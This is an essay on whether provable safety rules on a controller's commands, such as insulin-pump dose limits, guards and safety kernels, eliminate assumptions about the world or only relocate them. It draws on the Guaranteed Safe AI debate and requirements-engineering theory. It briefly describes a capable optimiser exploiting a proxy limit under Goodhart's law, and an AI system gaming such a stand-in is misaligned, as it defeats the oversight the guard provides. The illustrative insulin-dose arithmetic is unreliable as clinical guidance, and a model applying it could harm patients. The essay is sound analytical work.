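# Do Safety Rules on Commands Remove Assumptions About the World or Only Move Them?

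## What a rule on commands is, and what is in dispute

An insulin pump is a small computer-controlled device that delivers insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose (sugar), through a thin tube under the skin. People with diabetes wear one because their bodies do not make enough insulin. An overdose can push glucose so low that the wearer loses consciousness or dies. To prevent this, an engineer can write a safety rule about the pump's output, "never deliver more than U units in four hours", where U is a number that somebody has to choose. The engineer can instead write a rule about the wearer, "never let glucose fall too low".

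A program can check the dose rule from the pump's command log alone. The log lists each dose with the time of the command, and the rule holds if, at every moment, the doses commanded over the previous four hours add up to U or less. Suppose U is 10 and the log shows 4 units at 8:00, 3 at 9:30 and 2 at 11:00. If the software commands 3 more at 11:30, the four-hour total would be 12, so a checker can block the command or cut it to 1 unit. If it cuts the dose to 1 unit, the total falls to 6 just after noon, when the 8:00 dose drops out of the window, and the software can then command up to 4 more. The check takes only addition and needs no facts about the wearer, not even the current glucose reading. Because the rule is precise, a programmer can also prove in advance that no run of the software ever produces a log that breaks it.

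Unlike the rule on commands, the glucose rule cannot be checked from the log alone. Two wearers could have the same log, showing 9 units of insulin by 11:00. One ate a large breakfast, and the insulin brings glucose back to normal. The other ate almost nothing and spent the morning running, so the same 9 units are dangerous. Guaranteeing in advance that the pump will keep to the glucose rule would require some description of how insulin, food and exercise affect glucose in the body.

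An *interface invariant* is a condition that every command crossing the boundary between a controller and the physical world must satisfy, such as the four-hour limit. A *requirement* is a statement of what must be true in the world, such as that glucose stays above a danger level. A *world assumption* is a statement about how the environment behaves whatever the controller does, such as that the wearer does not also inject insulin by hand. The *sufficiency claim* is that if the interface invariant holds and the world assumptions are true, the requirement holds too. The word "deliver" in the dose rule also relies on a world assumption, that the wearer receives the dose the software commanded. The log records only the command, and a leaking tube may deliver less.

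The checker that cut the 11:30 dose is a *guard*, a simple, separately assured component that checks commands at run time and blocks or replaces those that break a rule. U marks one edge of the pump's *operating envelope*, the range of conditions or commands within which engineers judge a system safe to run. Many pumps now read a glucose sensor and adjust the dose themselves, so the pump and body form a *closed loop*, a controller and a physical system that affect each other over time. Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks that the specification is the right one for the world. A proof that the software never exceeds U is verification, and it does not establish whether U is low enough to protect this wearer, which is a question for validation.

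Everyone agrees that the dose rule is easier to prove, but they disagree about whether a rule on commands removes the need for a model of the body. One view is that it does. The other is that the choice of U still depends on such a model, which nobody has written down or proved.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the perception gap

Much of the recent argument grew out of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of methods for making AI systems safe by proof. The methods have three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect its environment. The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. For an insulin pump, the world model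 would be equations for insulin and glucose, the specification would be a minimum glucose level, and the verifier would be a program that checks a proof that, under those equations, the pump keeps glucose at or above that minimum.

Dalrymple and colleagues include a world model because of the difference between the two pump rules. Without one, they write, a verifier can establish only how inputs relate to outputs, and people usually care about how inputs relate to outcomes. The model need not be complete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the context of use, but it should cover every future effect that bears on the specification. They concede that engineers may not be able to write an accurate enough model by hand for systems that deal directly with human users, economies or ecosystems.

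They also rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each approach would give if it succeeded. Neither end of the scale has a world model. At Level 0, assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and in how engineers built the system. At Level 5, the specification holds in all possible worlds, so no model is necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues do not place rules on commands on this scale, but the dose rule seems to fit at both ends. It fits Level 5 as a statement about the software's commands, because it holds whatever the wearer's body does. As a way of keeping the wearer alive, it is close to Level 0, because U has unstated beliefs about bodies built into it. Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these two readings.

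A rule on commands is a stand-in for the thing people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one kind of stand-in, the "conservative" specification, which aims to be sufficient for safety without being necessary for it. The dose rule is meant to be one of these, so it will sometimes block a dose that would have done no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn about Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A stand-in that tracks harm well in ordinary use can stop tracking it when a capable system optimises against it. A simple pump controller rarely goes near the limit, but one that searches hard for the best average glucose, subject only to the limit, might stay at it for hours, which would make a slightly generous U matter much more.

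The proposal also faces a separate problem on the input side, called the *perception gap*. It is hard to state formally what it means for a system to interpret raw sensor data correctly. A self-driving car has to find pedestrians in camera images, and nobody has a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the specification for the whole vehicle instead, since "the car does not hit anyone" can be defined formally even if "the detector is right" cannot. Proving that property still requires some account of how the detector errs.

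An insulin pump's glucose reading is a *symbolic input*, one that reaches the controller already as a number or label. So are the frequency and power readings in an electricity grid. In such domains an engineer can write a rule entirely in numbers, without defining what anything looks like. This narrows the perception gap but does not close it. A glucose sensor can drift or lag, so any rule that uses its reading must assume that the reading is close to the truth. A laboratory can test that assumption, which makes it far more tractable than a definition of "pedestrian". If the rule is also about commands, it appears to need no world model either, which explains much of the appeal. But predicting the outcome of a command still requires more than accurate inputs, since even a perfectly accurate glucose reading at 11:00 does not settle what 3 more units of insulin will do by 13:00.

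### The exchange over world models

The wording of this dispute comes from *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a short talk by Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used library that tests software on randomly generated inputs. Hatfield-Dodds says formal verification has a place in a portfolio of methods, but objects to overstating what it can do. Given a world model, a specification and a verifier, Hatfield-Dodds says, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. At that point, Hatfield-Dodds would rather see the effort go into direct threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not.

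Dickson (2024) had made a related argument slightly earlier, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Proofs are about systems of symbols, so a proof about a deployed machine covers only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, free of certain bugs, but no guarantee that the craft would land or that a short circuit or faulty transistor would not stop the software.

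This correctly describes what proofs are about, but it is also true of every engineering calculation, so it cannot show by itself that proofs about models are worth little. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers had a deeper theory. Better materials and inspection presumably explain some of the improvement, but structural theory helped too, even though it is also a simplified representation.

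Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann grants that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. But Ammann argues that the model only has to be a *sound overapproximation*, which allows for every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving its exact value. A run-time monitor can then compare observations with the model and hand control to a cautious backup when they diverge. Ammann also argues that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that in this one they are at least written down where people can audit them.

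That last point is a fair answer to the preference for threat modelling, because a list of threats also depends on assumptions, starting with the assumption that the list is complete. It is a weaker answer to the charge of moving the problem, because writing assumptions down makes false ones easier to find, but somebody still has to check them.

Hatfield-Dodds disagreed in a comment under Ammann's post, arguing that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility and to powerful near-future AI when discussing importance. Hatfield-Dodds also rejected the idea that anyone can build useful sound overapproximations for non-trivial properties, and asked for a working demonstration. The complaint about shifting domains mostly doesn't apply to a device like an insulin pump, because the pump is a closed domain and nobody offers its dose limit as protection against general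 AI. Ammann draws a similar boundary, saying the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics do not dominate, but not chatbots.

By 2026 the two sides were describing the situation in similar terms. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann expects AI to make proofs far easier to produce. As that happens, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit with care. This is close to saying that the problem has moved, but Ammann counts it as progress because a small team can review a page of assumptions more feasibly than a million lines of code. The programme's first area of application is cybersecurity, with energy systems and medical devices to follow as the tools mature, so it cannot yet settle the dispute for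 pumps or grids.

This debate is about world models in general, and mostly about advanced AI. Rules on commands come up only in passing, most usefully in a disagreement over machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds took an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to mean that such a machine should prove each sequence safe for humans, and said this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in another comment under Ammann's post that the proposal was much narrower. A biosafety board would list the allowed sequences, and the machine would provably refuse all others.

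Omohundro's version is an interface invariant, which can be proved without any biology. The biology is still necessary, but the board is now responsible for it, so a sceptic can say that it has only moved. However, the board needs less biology than a machine judging arbitrary DNA would, because the board has to vouch only for sequences it already understands, while the machine would have to predict the effects of sequences that nobody has seen. Ammann sketches another route, in which a model compares each protein that a virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejects any virus that might enter them. This would block some useful gene therapies, and it puts much of the biology back inside the formal model.

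A commenter on Dickson's post made the same distinction about software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is harder to prove that the program will never set off an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, because the proof would have to include every way the rest of the world can break.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection is stronger when applied to rules on commands, and Ammann's reply is weaker. A framework with an explicit world model moves assumptions about the world into a document that people can read. A bare limit of U units moves them into a single number, which does not show which wearers, meals or sensor errors its author had in mind. Someone who proposes a dose limit must also write out the sufficiency claim before they can argue that its assumptions are explicit.

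### Strong and weak forms of each view

Both positions have a strong and a weak form, and people often state the strong one but then defend the weak one. The sceptic's strong claim is that proving a rule on commands gains nothing, because all the difficulty reappears in the sufficiency claim; the weak claim is that the proof does not cover everything. The defender's strong claim is that no assumptions about the world remain; the weak claim is that those remaining are fewer, or easier to check, than the ones a full world model would need.

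The weak claims are compatible. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), an essay by someone who works on formal verification, in effect holds both. It distinguishes the gap between a specification and the program that implements it from the gap between the specification and the world. A proof closes the first gap but not the second. On this account the sceptic's strong claim already looks doubtful, since software that miscounts doses is a real danger and a proof removes it. No one in the exchange clearly makes the defender's strong claim. Ammann disclaims "100% safety", and Level 5 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues comes near the claim only for properties that hold in every world. So most of the disagreement is about the defender's weak claim, which is a matter of degree and needs evidence.

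We can weigh that evidence by asking four questions. One is how many assumptions about the world remain once the rule is proved. The count can mislead, because "the wearer responds normally to insulin" is one sentence but contains dozens of claims. So the strength of each assumption, meaning how much it rules out, also matters. For a pump sold to adults, "the wearer weighs more than 40 kilograms" is a weak assumption, while "the wearer always eats within half an hour of a dose" is a strong one that people will break every week.

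It also matters who checks the assumptions, and when. A proof checker can confirm the arithmetic of the dose rule, but only somebody with medical knowledge can say whether U suits a particular patient, and each party may believe another has checked. The check can happen at design, before sale, while the pump is running, or after an injury. Hatfield-Dodds remarks in the same exchange that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless for anyone who had a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but if the guarantee depends on the wearer eating lunch, monitoring is still useful, provided that somebody recorded lunch as an assumption and gave the pump a way to detect a missed one.

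## What logic shows about rules on commands

The general form of this dispute is older than the argument about AI. In the 1990s Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who studied how engineers write software requirements, asked how a program can satisfy a customer whose wishes concern things the program never touches. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) answers with the example of a lift.

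The customer wants the lift car to come to the floor where somebody pressed a button, but the software can only switch a motor on and off, set its direction and read a sensor at each floor. Jackson calls events and states in which the machine and its environment both take part *shared phenomena*, and they form the boundary between the two. The software controls some of them, such as the motor switch, and the environment controls others, such as the floor sensor. The car's position is not one of them, so the engineer needs facts about the lift to work out how the switch affects it. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises 8 more inches after the motor stops. The rule "switch the motor off when the sensor comes on" therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a worn brake lets the car rise 12 inches instead,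 the software does the same thing but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor.

Jackson writes the general relation as an entailment. With W for the world assumptions, S for the specification of the machine and R for the requirement, it is:

W, S ⊢ R

S is a condition that the machine must make true of the shared phenomena, and an interface invariant is one kind of S. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment. The sufficiency claim is that this deduction works.

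A proof that the pump's software meets S uses premises about the program and the computer's behaviour to reach a conclusion about the command log. Glucose is not in these premises, so the proof cannot establish anything nontrivial about it. Jackson requires that programmers be able to show that a machine can satisfy S without appealing to any property of the environment. This independence from the environment makes the dose rule provable, but it also means the proof cannot show what happens to the wearer.

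Jackson also insists that the relation is an entailment and not an implication. Anyone can assert the implication "if the doses stay under U, the wearer is safe", but unless it is true by logic alone, it is another assertion about the environment and belongs in W. Suppose a manufacturer lists two assumptions, that the wearer does not inject insulin by hand and that the pump delivers what the software commands, and then adds that 10 units in four hours cannot cause a dangerous low. The manufacturer now has three assumptions, and the third contains nearly all the physiology.

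S is much easier to write down than R because, as Jackson points out, engineers have already formalised the shared phenomena by building hardware that leaves no doubt about them. People may argue about whether one car hit another, but not about whether someone pressed a key on a keyboard. Zave sums up her work with Jackson by calling the environment "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

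### Sensors and actuators

Another model from the same period, by David Parnas and Jan Madey, divides the boundary more finely. As Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum (2013) describe it in *From System Requirements to Software Requirements in the Four-Variable Model*, the *monitored* variables are the physical quantities the system measures, and the *controlled* variables are the ones it influences. The software receives *input* variables and produces *output* variables, and has no direct access to the monitored or controlled ones. For the pump, the monitored variable is the glucose in the wearer's body, the input is the number that reaches the software, the output is the dose command, and the controlled variable is the insulin that enters the body.

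Five relations connect the variables. IN describes how the sensors turn monitored quantities into inputs, SOF how the software turns inputs into outputs, and OUT how the actuators turn outputs into controlled quantities. NAT describes the natural constraints relating the monitored and controlled quantities, including how glucose responds to insulin. REQ is the behaviour the customer requires. The system is acceptable if REQ holds whenever NAT, IN, SOF and OUT all hold. A proof about the software establishes only SOF, so NAT, IN and OUT are all part of W.

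This model gives some support to command rules. The four-hour dose limit restricts only the output variable, so the software needs no input except a clock to apply it. The software will keep to the limit however far the glucose sensor drifts. The proof that the rule holds therefore barely depends on IN, which can't be said of any rule that uses the glucose reading. All of NAT remains, and OUT remains too, because a pump that delivers 1.2 units for each unit commanded will put 12 units into the wearer when the log shows 10.

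A rule can fail because of a false belief about the physics, even when every sensor works. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), a set of university lecture slides, retells Jackson's example of an aircraft that overshot a runway. The avionics allowed reverse thrust only if sensors detected that the wheels were turning, because the developers assumed that an aircraft moving along a runway has turning wheels. But the runway was wet, and the aircraft was sliding without its wheels turning. The sensors reported this correctly, and the software blocked the pilot's command, as its rule required.

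### The weakest assumption

How little could W contain? To answer that, let a "world" be a complete account of what would happen under every possible sequence of commands. For a rule S and a requirement R, collect all the worlds in which every command sequence that obeys S leads to an outcome that meets R:

A(S, R) = { w : for every command sequence c that satisfies S, the outcome of c in w satisfies R }

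This set is the *weakest assumption* under which S secures R. Any other W is good enough exactly when every world it allows is in A(S, R). The weakest assumption is trivial, meaning it rules nothing out, only if S secures R in every conceivable world.

No rule on commands passes that test if the requirement is about the physical world and could fail without the device. If somebody cuts the wires between the controller and its actuators and the harm happens anyway, the controller can obey S perfectly while R is false. Lowering the pump's dose limit U permits fewer command sequences, so it can only enlarge the set of worlds in which the wearer is safe from lows. But even at the strictest limit, U = 0, the wearer can still inject too much insulin by hand, so the limit still relies on the assumption that they won't.

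A defender might weaken the requirement so that the pump must only never *cause* a low. The cut wires then no longer violate it, but a world in which the reservoir empties itself into the wearer without any command still does. The requirement that does pass is "the software never commands more than U units in four hours", which is S itself. The dose rule was read this way when it reached the top of the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed.

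Godfrey and colleagues set their students a similar puzzle. The specification is that a traffic light never shows green in two crossing directions at once, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. The specification ensures the requirement only on the assumption that drivers obey the law and cars work. The students have to make this assumption unnecessary, and the suggested answer is steel walls that pop up on red, with the light controlling the cars by radio. This design still depends on working hardware and a supply of power, but it no longer depends on drivers obeying the law. An engineer can test a steel wall far more easily than the habits of every driver in a city, so W has changed into something easier to check, which fits the weak form of the defender's view.

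In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculate a weakest assumption for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a neural network, which estimates its position and heading from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of straight ahead. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as a machine with finitely many states, let the network's estimates take any value, and computed which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. On a coarse grid, the model had 99 states and the assumption had 7. On the finest grid, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the computation took less than a minute and a half.

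The assumption can hold even when the network is wrong. When the aircraft is far to one side and turned sharply, three of the nine possible estimates are safe on the coarse grid, although only one is correct. This gives some hope that W can be modest. But a weak assumption can still be false. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and found that the probability that it breaks the assumption at some point approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

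They could calculate the assumption only because they had a model of the aircraft. Likewise, the set A(S, R) for the pump exists whether or not anybody understands the human body, but nobody can describe it without a model of how glucose responds to insulin. The defender can reply that nobody has to find the weakest assumption, because a cruder and stronger one is enough if it is true. Engineers may be able to confirm that one without a full model.

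Păsăreanu and colleagues also prove that an assumption becomes stricter when fewer of the shared phenomena may appear in it, and that sometimes no assumption is strict enough. Similarly, a guard that reads only the dose log must use a limit that is safe for every glucose level and meal compatible with that log, so either U must be very low or W must exclude many situations. Letting the guard read the glucose sensor relaxes this requirement, but the argument then depends on IN again. An engineer can therefore rely less on the sensor by relying more on the wearer, or the reverse.

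The deduction also works trivially if we assume something impossible or assume the requirement itself. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), a paper on constructing systems automatically from specifications, rules out one version of this by requiring that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. "The wearer never receives too much insulin" fails this test as an assumption about the wearer, because the pump can make it false.

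### Limits built into the hardware

The strongest case for removing assumptions comes from taking the rule out of software. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes physical bounds on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever state its software is in. Young compares them to a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high, regardless of any argument. The proposal is still a conceptual agenda, without a device or an experiment, but the idea is sound as far as it goes. If a clutch in a robot's arm slips above a certain force, that limit holds without any proof about the robot's software, however large or strange the software is.

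A household circuit breaker rated at 16 amperes protects the wiring from overheating, provided that the electrician chose a cable thick enough for that current. The same limit does not protect a person who touches a live wire, because about a tenth of an ampere through the chest can kill.

A force limit on a robot arm needs at least these premises:

- The clutch still slips at its rated force after years of wear, and nobody has bypassed it.
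- That force is harmless to whoever the arm touches, including a child, and to whichever part of the body it touches.
- The arm is not holding a knife, which concentrates a small force on a tiny area.
- Nothing within reach can do harm after a gentle push, such as a gas tap or a pan of hot oil.
- Nobody will come to harm because the arm was too weak or too slow.

Only the first of these is about the machine itself, and it is less simple than it looks. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, treats hardware as a line of defence but also examines vulnerabilities in sensors, chips and actuators.

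Young motivates the proposal with a result from information theory. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful and I the specification given to the AI. Young argues that the information I carries about O is always less than the total uncertainty in O, so no finite specification fully captures harm. The mutual information is H(O) − H(O|I), where H measures uncertainty, so it is less than H(O) exactly when some uncertainty about harm remains after reading the specification. Young infers that some always remains from the premise that harm is external to the specification, and the argument depends mostly on that premise. Even if we accept the result, it does not count against physical bounds, because a bound only has to stay on the safe side of harm, not capture it. But somebody has to decide how many newtons are on the safe side, and that is a judgment about harm, so it belongs in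 W.

### Faults of commission and omission

The last premise about the robot arm concerns harm from doing too little, which limits on commands cannot deal with for a formal reason. In computer security, a *kernel* is a small component that every access to protected information must pass through, so that engineers can trust the system without trusting the rest of its software. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether the same structure could protect people from machines, and concluded that it can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain *faults of commission*, in which a system does something it should not. In a *fault of omission*, a system fails to do something it should.

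The formal statement is short. Let op\* be the set of all finite sequences of operations, including operations by software outside the kernel. The kernel maintains a safety property P if:

for every σ in op\*, P(σ)

So P must hold however badly the other software behaves, which makes the guarantee strong but limits what P can be. The sequences in op\* include the empty one, in which nothing happens, so P must be true of a system that never does anything. Such a system satisfies "Never command more than U units" but not "Deliver insulin when glucose is high", and a kernel that can only block commands cannot make it satisfy the second rule. A wearer who depends on the pump can die of high glucose while the pump delivers nothing and obeys every dose limit.

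Paul Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, tried the idea on a realistic case. (He is a software engineer, not the Nora Ammann of the guaranteed-safe proposal.) The kernel maintains four properties from an American standard for traffic signals. In normal operation, at least one of any two conflicting directions is always red. A light can leave red only after conflicting lights have been red for a set clearance time, and it can leave yellow only after a set warning time. After an error, the lights must flash for a minimum period before normal operation resumes. Ammann sketches proofs that no sequence of requests can break any of these properties. Other researchers had found a sequence that made an earlier published controller turn a light from green to red without showing yellow, and this kernel would have caught it.

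Ammann's kernel takes its times from a table that a traffic engineer fills in. The standard allows a yellow time of 3 to 25.5 seconds and a clearance time of 0 to 25.5 seconds. The proofs hold for any values in those ranges, including a clearance time of zero, so whether cars have time to leave the junction depends on the engineer's knowledge of that junction. Ammann says that deriving the right safety properties is crucial but beyond the paper's scope.

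The actuators are also outside the kernel's control. A short circuit can light two conflicting greens even though the software sent a safe sequence of commands, so Ammann keeps the separate hardware monitor that traffic lights already had. That monitor checks the signals themselves, but it requires only 2.6 seconds between any two conflicting greens. If an engineer had specified 6 seconds, the monitor would accept a 5-second gap that the kernel would reject.

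Omission is a problem here too. Ammann left the minimum green time out of the kernel because an ambulance may need to cut a green short, and doing so is not unsafe. But a controller that kept every light red forever would also satisfy all four properties. Drivers would eventually start crossing on red, so the system's own behavior would break the assumption that drivers obey the lights.

John Knight and Kevin Wika at the University of Virginia studied two harder systems. One was an experimental brain surgery device that uses six superconducting electromagnets to pull a small magnet through the patient's brain while X-ray cameras track it. The other was the university's research reactor. In *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* (1994), they identified 42 safety rules for the surgical device and 43 for the reactor. Their published examples show that few of the rules concern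 commands alone.

| Rule | Fault it prevents | What the guard needs besides the commands |
|---|---|---|
| Requested coil current stays between −100 and +100 amperes | Commission | Nothing |
| X-ray source stays off for 0.2 seconds before an "on" command | Commission | A clock |
| Total X-ray dose stays under 100 millirem | Commission | The dose from each exposure |
| Coil currents stay within 5 amperes of the predicted value | Commission | A current reading and a model of the coils |
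| Coil currents go to zero if the magnet moves faster than 2 mm per second | Omission | The magnet's speed, from the cameras |
| Reactor's regulating rod moves at least once per second, according to power | Omission | A power reading |
| Control rods drop into the core if coolant flow falls below 3,400 litres per minute | Omission | A flow reading |

A guard can prevent a fault of omission if it has the authority to act as well as to block. It then needs a sensor to detect when action is required and a safe action to take. A reactor has a safe action, since dropping the control rods stops the chain reaction. Cutting the current to the coils is a good response only if a stationary magnet in the brain does less harm than a fast-moving one. Stopping an insulin pump protects the wearer from low blood sugar for a while but becomes dangerous if it goes on too long. So each rule against omission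 adds something to W that a plain limit does not need.

*A Safety Kernel Architecture* (Wika and Knight, 1994) describes a kernel designed to work among large amounts of software that might be unreliable. The results supported Rushby's idea within a limited area. *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* (Wika, 1995) concludes that a kernel can feasibly enforce a significant set of rules, those directly related to the operation of devices, despite certain component failures. This is good evidence that guards are practical to build, but not that 100 millirem or 2 millimetres per second was the right limit, since those numbers came from the hazard analysis.

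### Guards that have to see

Rushby returned to the subject 35 years later, when the software to be guarded was machine learning. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides guarded AI systems into two classes. In an *assuredly guarded* system, components that use no AI can check and enforce the safety properties. The paper's example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, called a geofence. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays. In an *unassuredly guarded* system, the guard itself depends on AI, usually to perceive its surroundings. The standard example is a self-driving car. Its guard can check each planned manoeuvre against a map of nearby cars and pedestrians, but a neural network produces that map, so the check is unreliable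 if the map is wrong.

A guard that relies on learned perception has the perception gap too. Cars have some simple guards that avoid learned perception, such as automatic emergency braking, but these cover only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions.

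As with the drone, the guard on an insulin pump with a dose limit can tell whether its rule holds. That is a real advantage, but it does not establish that the rule is enough in either case. The geofence argument relies on the assumptions that the navigation system is accurate, that the guidance system can turn the drone around in a strong wind, and that nobody inside the fence will come to harm. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this, calling assumptions about the environment fundamental to writing requirements and "often the most difficult and fault-prone aspects" of the whole engineering effort.

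They also suggest changing the task until a simple guard is enough. An autonomous shuttle bus that shares a street with pedestrians needs learned perception, but one that runs on its own track does not. The steel walls at the traffic light work the same way. In both cases, engineers build something that makes an assumption true instead of relying on people to behave. This option gets little attention in the dispute about removing or moving assumptions. It may be the best one where it is affordable, though it is harder to see how anyone could do it inside a human body.

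### How much the world still has to supply

So the sceptic is right that W never disappears. The cut-wires argument shows this for any rule on commands and any requirement that could fail without the device, and better proof technology will not change it. But the argument applies equally to a nuclear reactor and a garden gate, so we cannot use it to decide which of them to worry about.

Logic can compare two sets of assumptions only when one follows from the other. "This wearer never injects insulin by hand" is weaker than "no wearer ever does", so an argument that needs only the weaker one is better. In most real choices, neither set entails the other. For example, a dose limit that ignores the glucose sensor needs stronger assumptions about meals, while one that uses the sensor needs assumptions about sensor drift. The choice then depends on how likely each set is to be false, which someone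 has to find out by studying actual wearers and sensors.

Engineers do not reliably record what they would need for this. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) extracted 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees from 104 research papers on computer-controlled physical systems. That is about four assumptions per paper, few enough to audit. But when they sorted the assumptions by subject, 54 per cent of the labels concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception. Li and colleagues think that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so. They single out one exception, a proof that holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. A pump maker could test such an assumption on recorded sensor data in an afternoon.

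Assumptions about people are harder to state precisely, and they go out of date. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 75 papers on how software engineers use knowledge of the setting in which a system will work. It reports recurring difficulties in acquiring, formalising and maintaining that knowledge. Maintenance matters for a dose limit because the wearer may lose weight, take up running or start a new medicine. The proof about the software stays valid if the software hasn't changed, but the assumptions about the wearer may no longer be true.

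## A worked example of the assumptions behind a dose limit

A few lines of arithmetic can give a limit on an insulin dose, and every number in them is an assumption about the wearer or the sensor. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody should use them to choose a dose. Glucose is measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and must never fall below 70, the usual threshold for low glucose.

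Suppose the sensor reads g, the wearer is not about to eat, and the software is about to command u units. If the sensor reads at most e too high, the true glucose is at least g − e. Exercise, or anything else the calculation leaves out, can lower it by up to d. Each unit of insulin lowers it by at most s, the wearer's highest *sensitivity*. Earlier doses have also left B units in the body that have yet to act. The lowest glucose can go is therefore:

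g − e − d − s(u + B)

This stays at or above 70 as long as:

u ≤ (g − e − d − 70)/s − B

The first row of the table assumes a reading of 180, a sensitivity of 50 and nothing else to allow for, which gives a limit of 110/50, or 2.2 units. Each later row drops one favourable assumption and keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Change | Largest safe dose (units) | World assumption the number carries |
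|---|---|---|
| s = 50; e, d and B all zero | 2.2 | A unit never lowers glucose by more than 50, the sensor never reads too high, nothing else lowers glucose, and no earlier insulin remains |
| s = 80 | 1.375 | A unit never lowers this wearer's glucose by more than 80 |
| e = 40 | 0.875 | The sensor never reads more than 40 too high |
| d = 30 | 0.5 | Exercise and other unmodelled effects never take off more than 30 |
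| B = 0.5 | 0 | At most half a unit from earlier doses has yet to act |

A reading of 180 leaves a margin of 110 above the floor. The allowances for sensor error (40), exercise (30) and the half unit of earlier insulin (40) use up all of it. Leaving the allowances out is dangerous if they turn out to be needed. If a wearer with a sensitivity of 80 received the 2.2 units in the top row, the same arithmetic would put their glucose down from 180 to 4, far below the level at which people lose consciousness.

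### Where the numbers come from

*Carbohydrate Counting in Children and Adolescents with Type 1 Diabetes* explains that clinicians often estimate sensitivity to fast-acting insulin by dividing 1,800 by the units a patient takes in a day. This gives a sensitivity of 50 for someone who takes 36 units a day and 80 for someone who takes 22.5. Infants and toddlers usually have higher sensitivities, of about 100 to 150. The group averages in *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Adjunctive Metformin Therapy in Overweight/Obese Youth* were lower, between 33 and 38, with standard deviations of 10 to 13.5. So 50 and 80 are both ordinary values, but neither is safe to assume for everybody.

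The clinical rule gives a working estimate of insulin sensitivity, but the formula needs the highest sensitivity that ever occurs. *Diurnal Variation of Real-Life Insulin Sensitivity Factor Among Children and Adolescents* (Hegab, 2022) followed 93 patients aged 6 to 18 and found that they needed larger correction doses in the morning than during the rest of the day. A sensitivity fitted to morning data would therefore be too low for the afternoon and would make the dose limit too high.

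This matters for designs that put a guard around an unpredictable controller. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), a language model proposes each dose and a hard-coded layer reduces it if too much insulin would be active at once. The paper describes the pump as impervious to isolated errors by the language model, but the cap depends on values for each patient's sensitivity and total daily insulin. If somebody enters a sensitivity of 50 for a patient whose true value is 80, a cap calculated as in the table would be 60 per cent too high, and the guard would still enforce it.

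The error e is easier to measure, because a laboratory can compare sensor readings with blood samples. An e of 40 allows for a reading of 180 when the true value is 140, which is about 29 per cent too high. In *A Prospective Multicenter Assessment of the Accuracy and Safety*, a study of one sensor on 71 people, 98.2 per cent of 8,174 readings were within 30 per cent of the blood value. About 150 readings had larger errors, though some of these were too low, which is harmless for this purpose. An e of 40 is therefore a reasonable allowance but not a true maximum.

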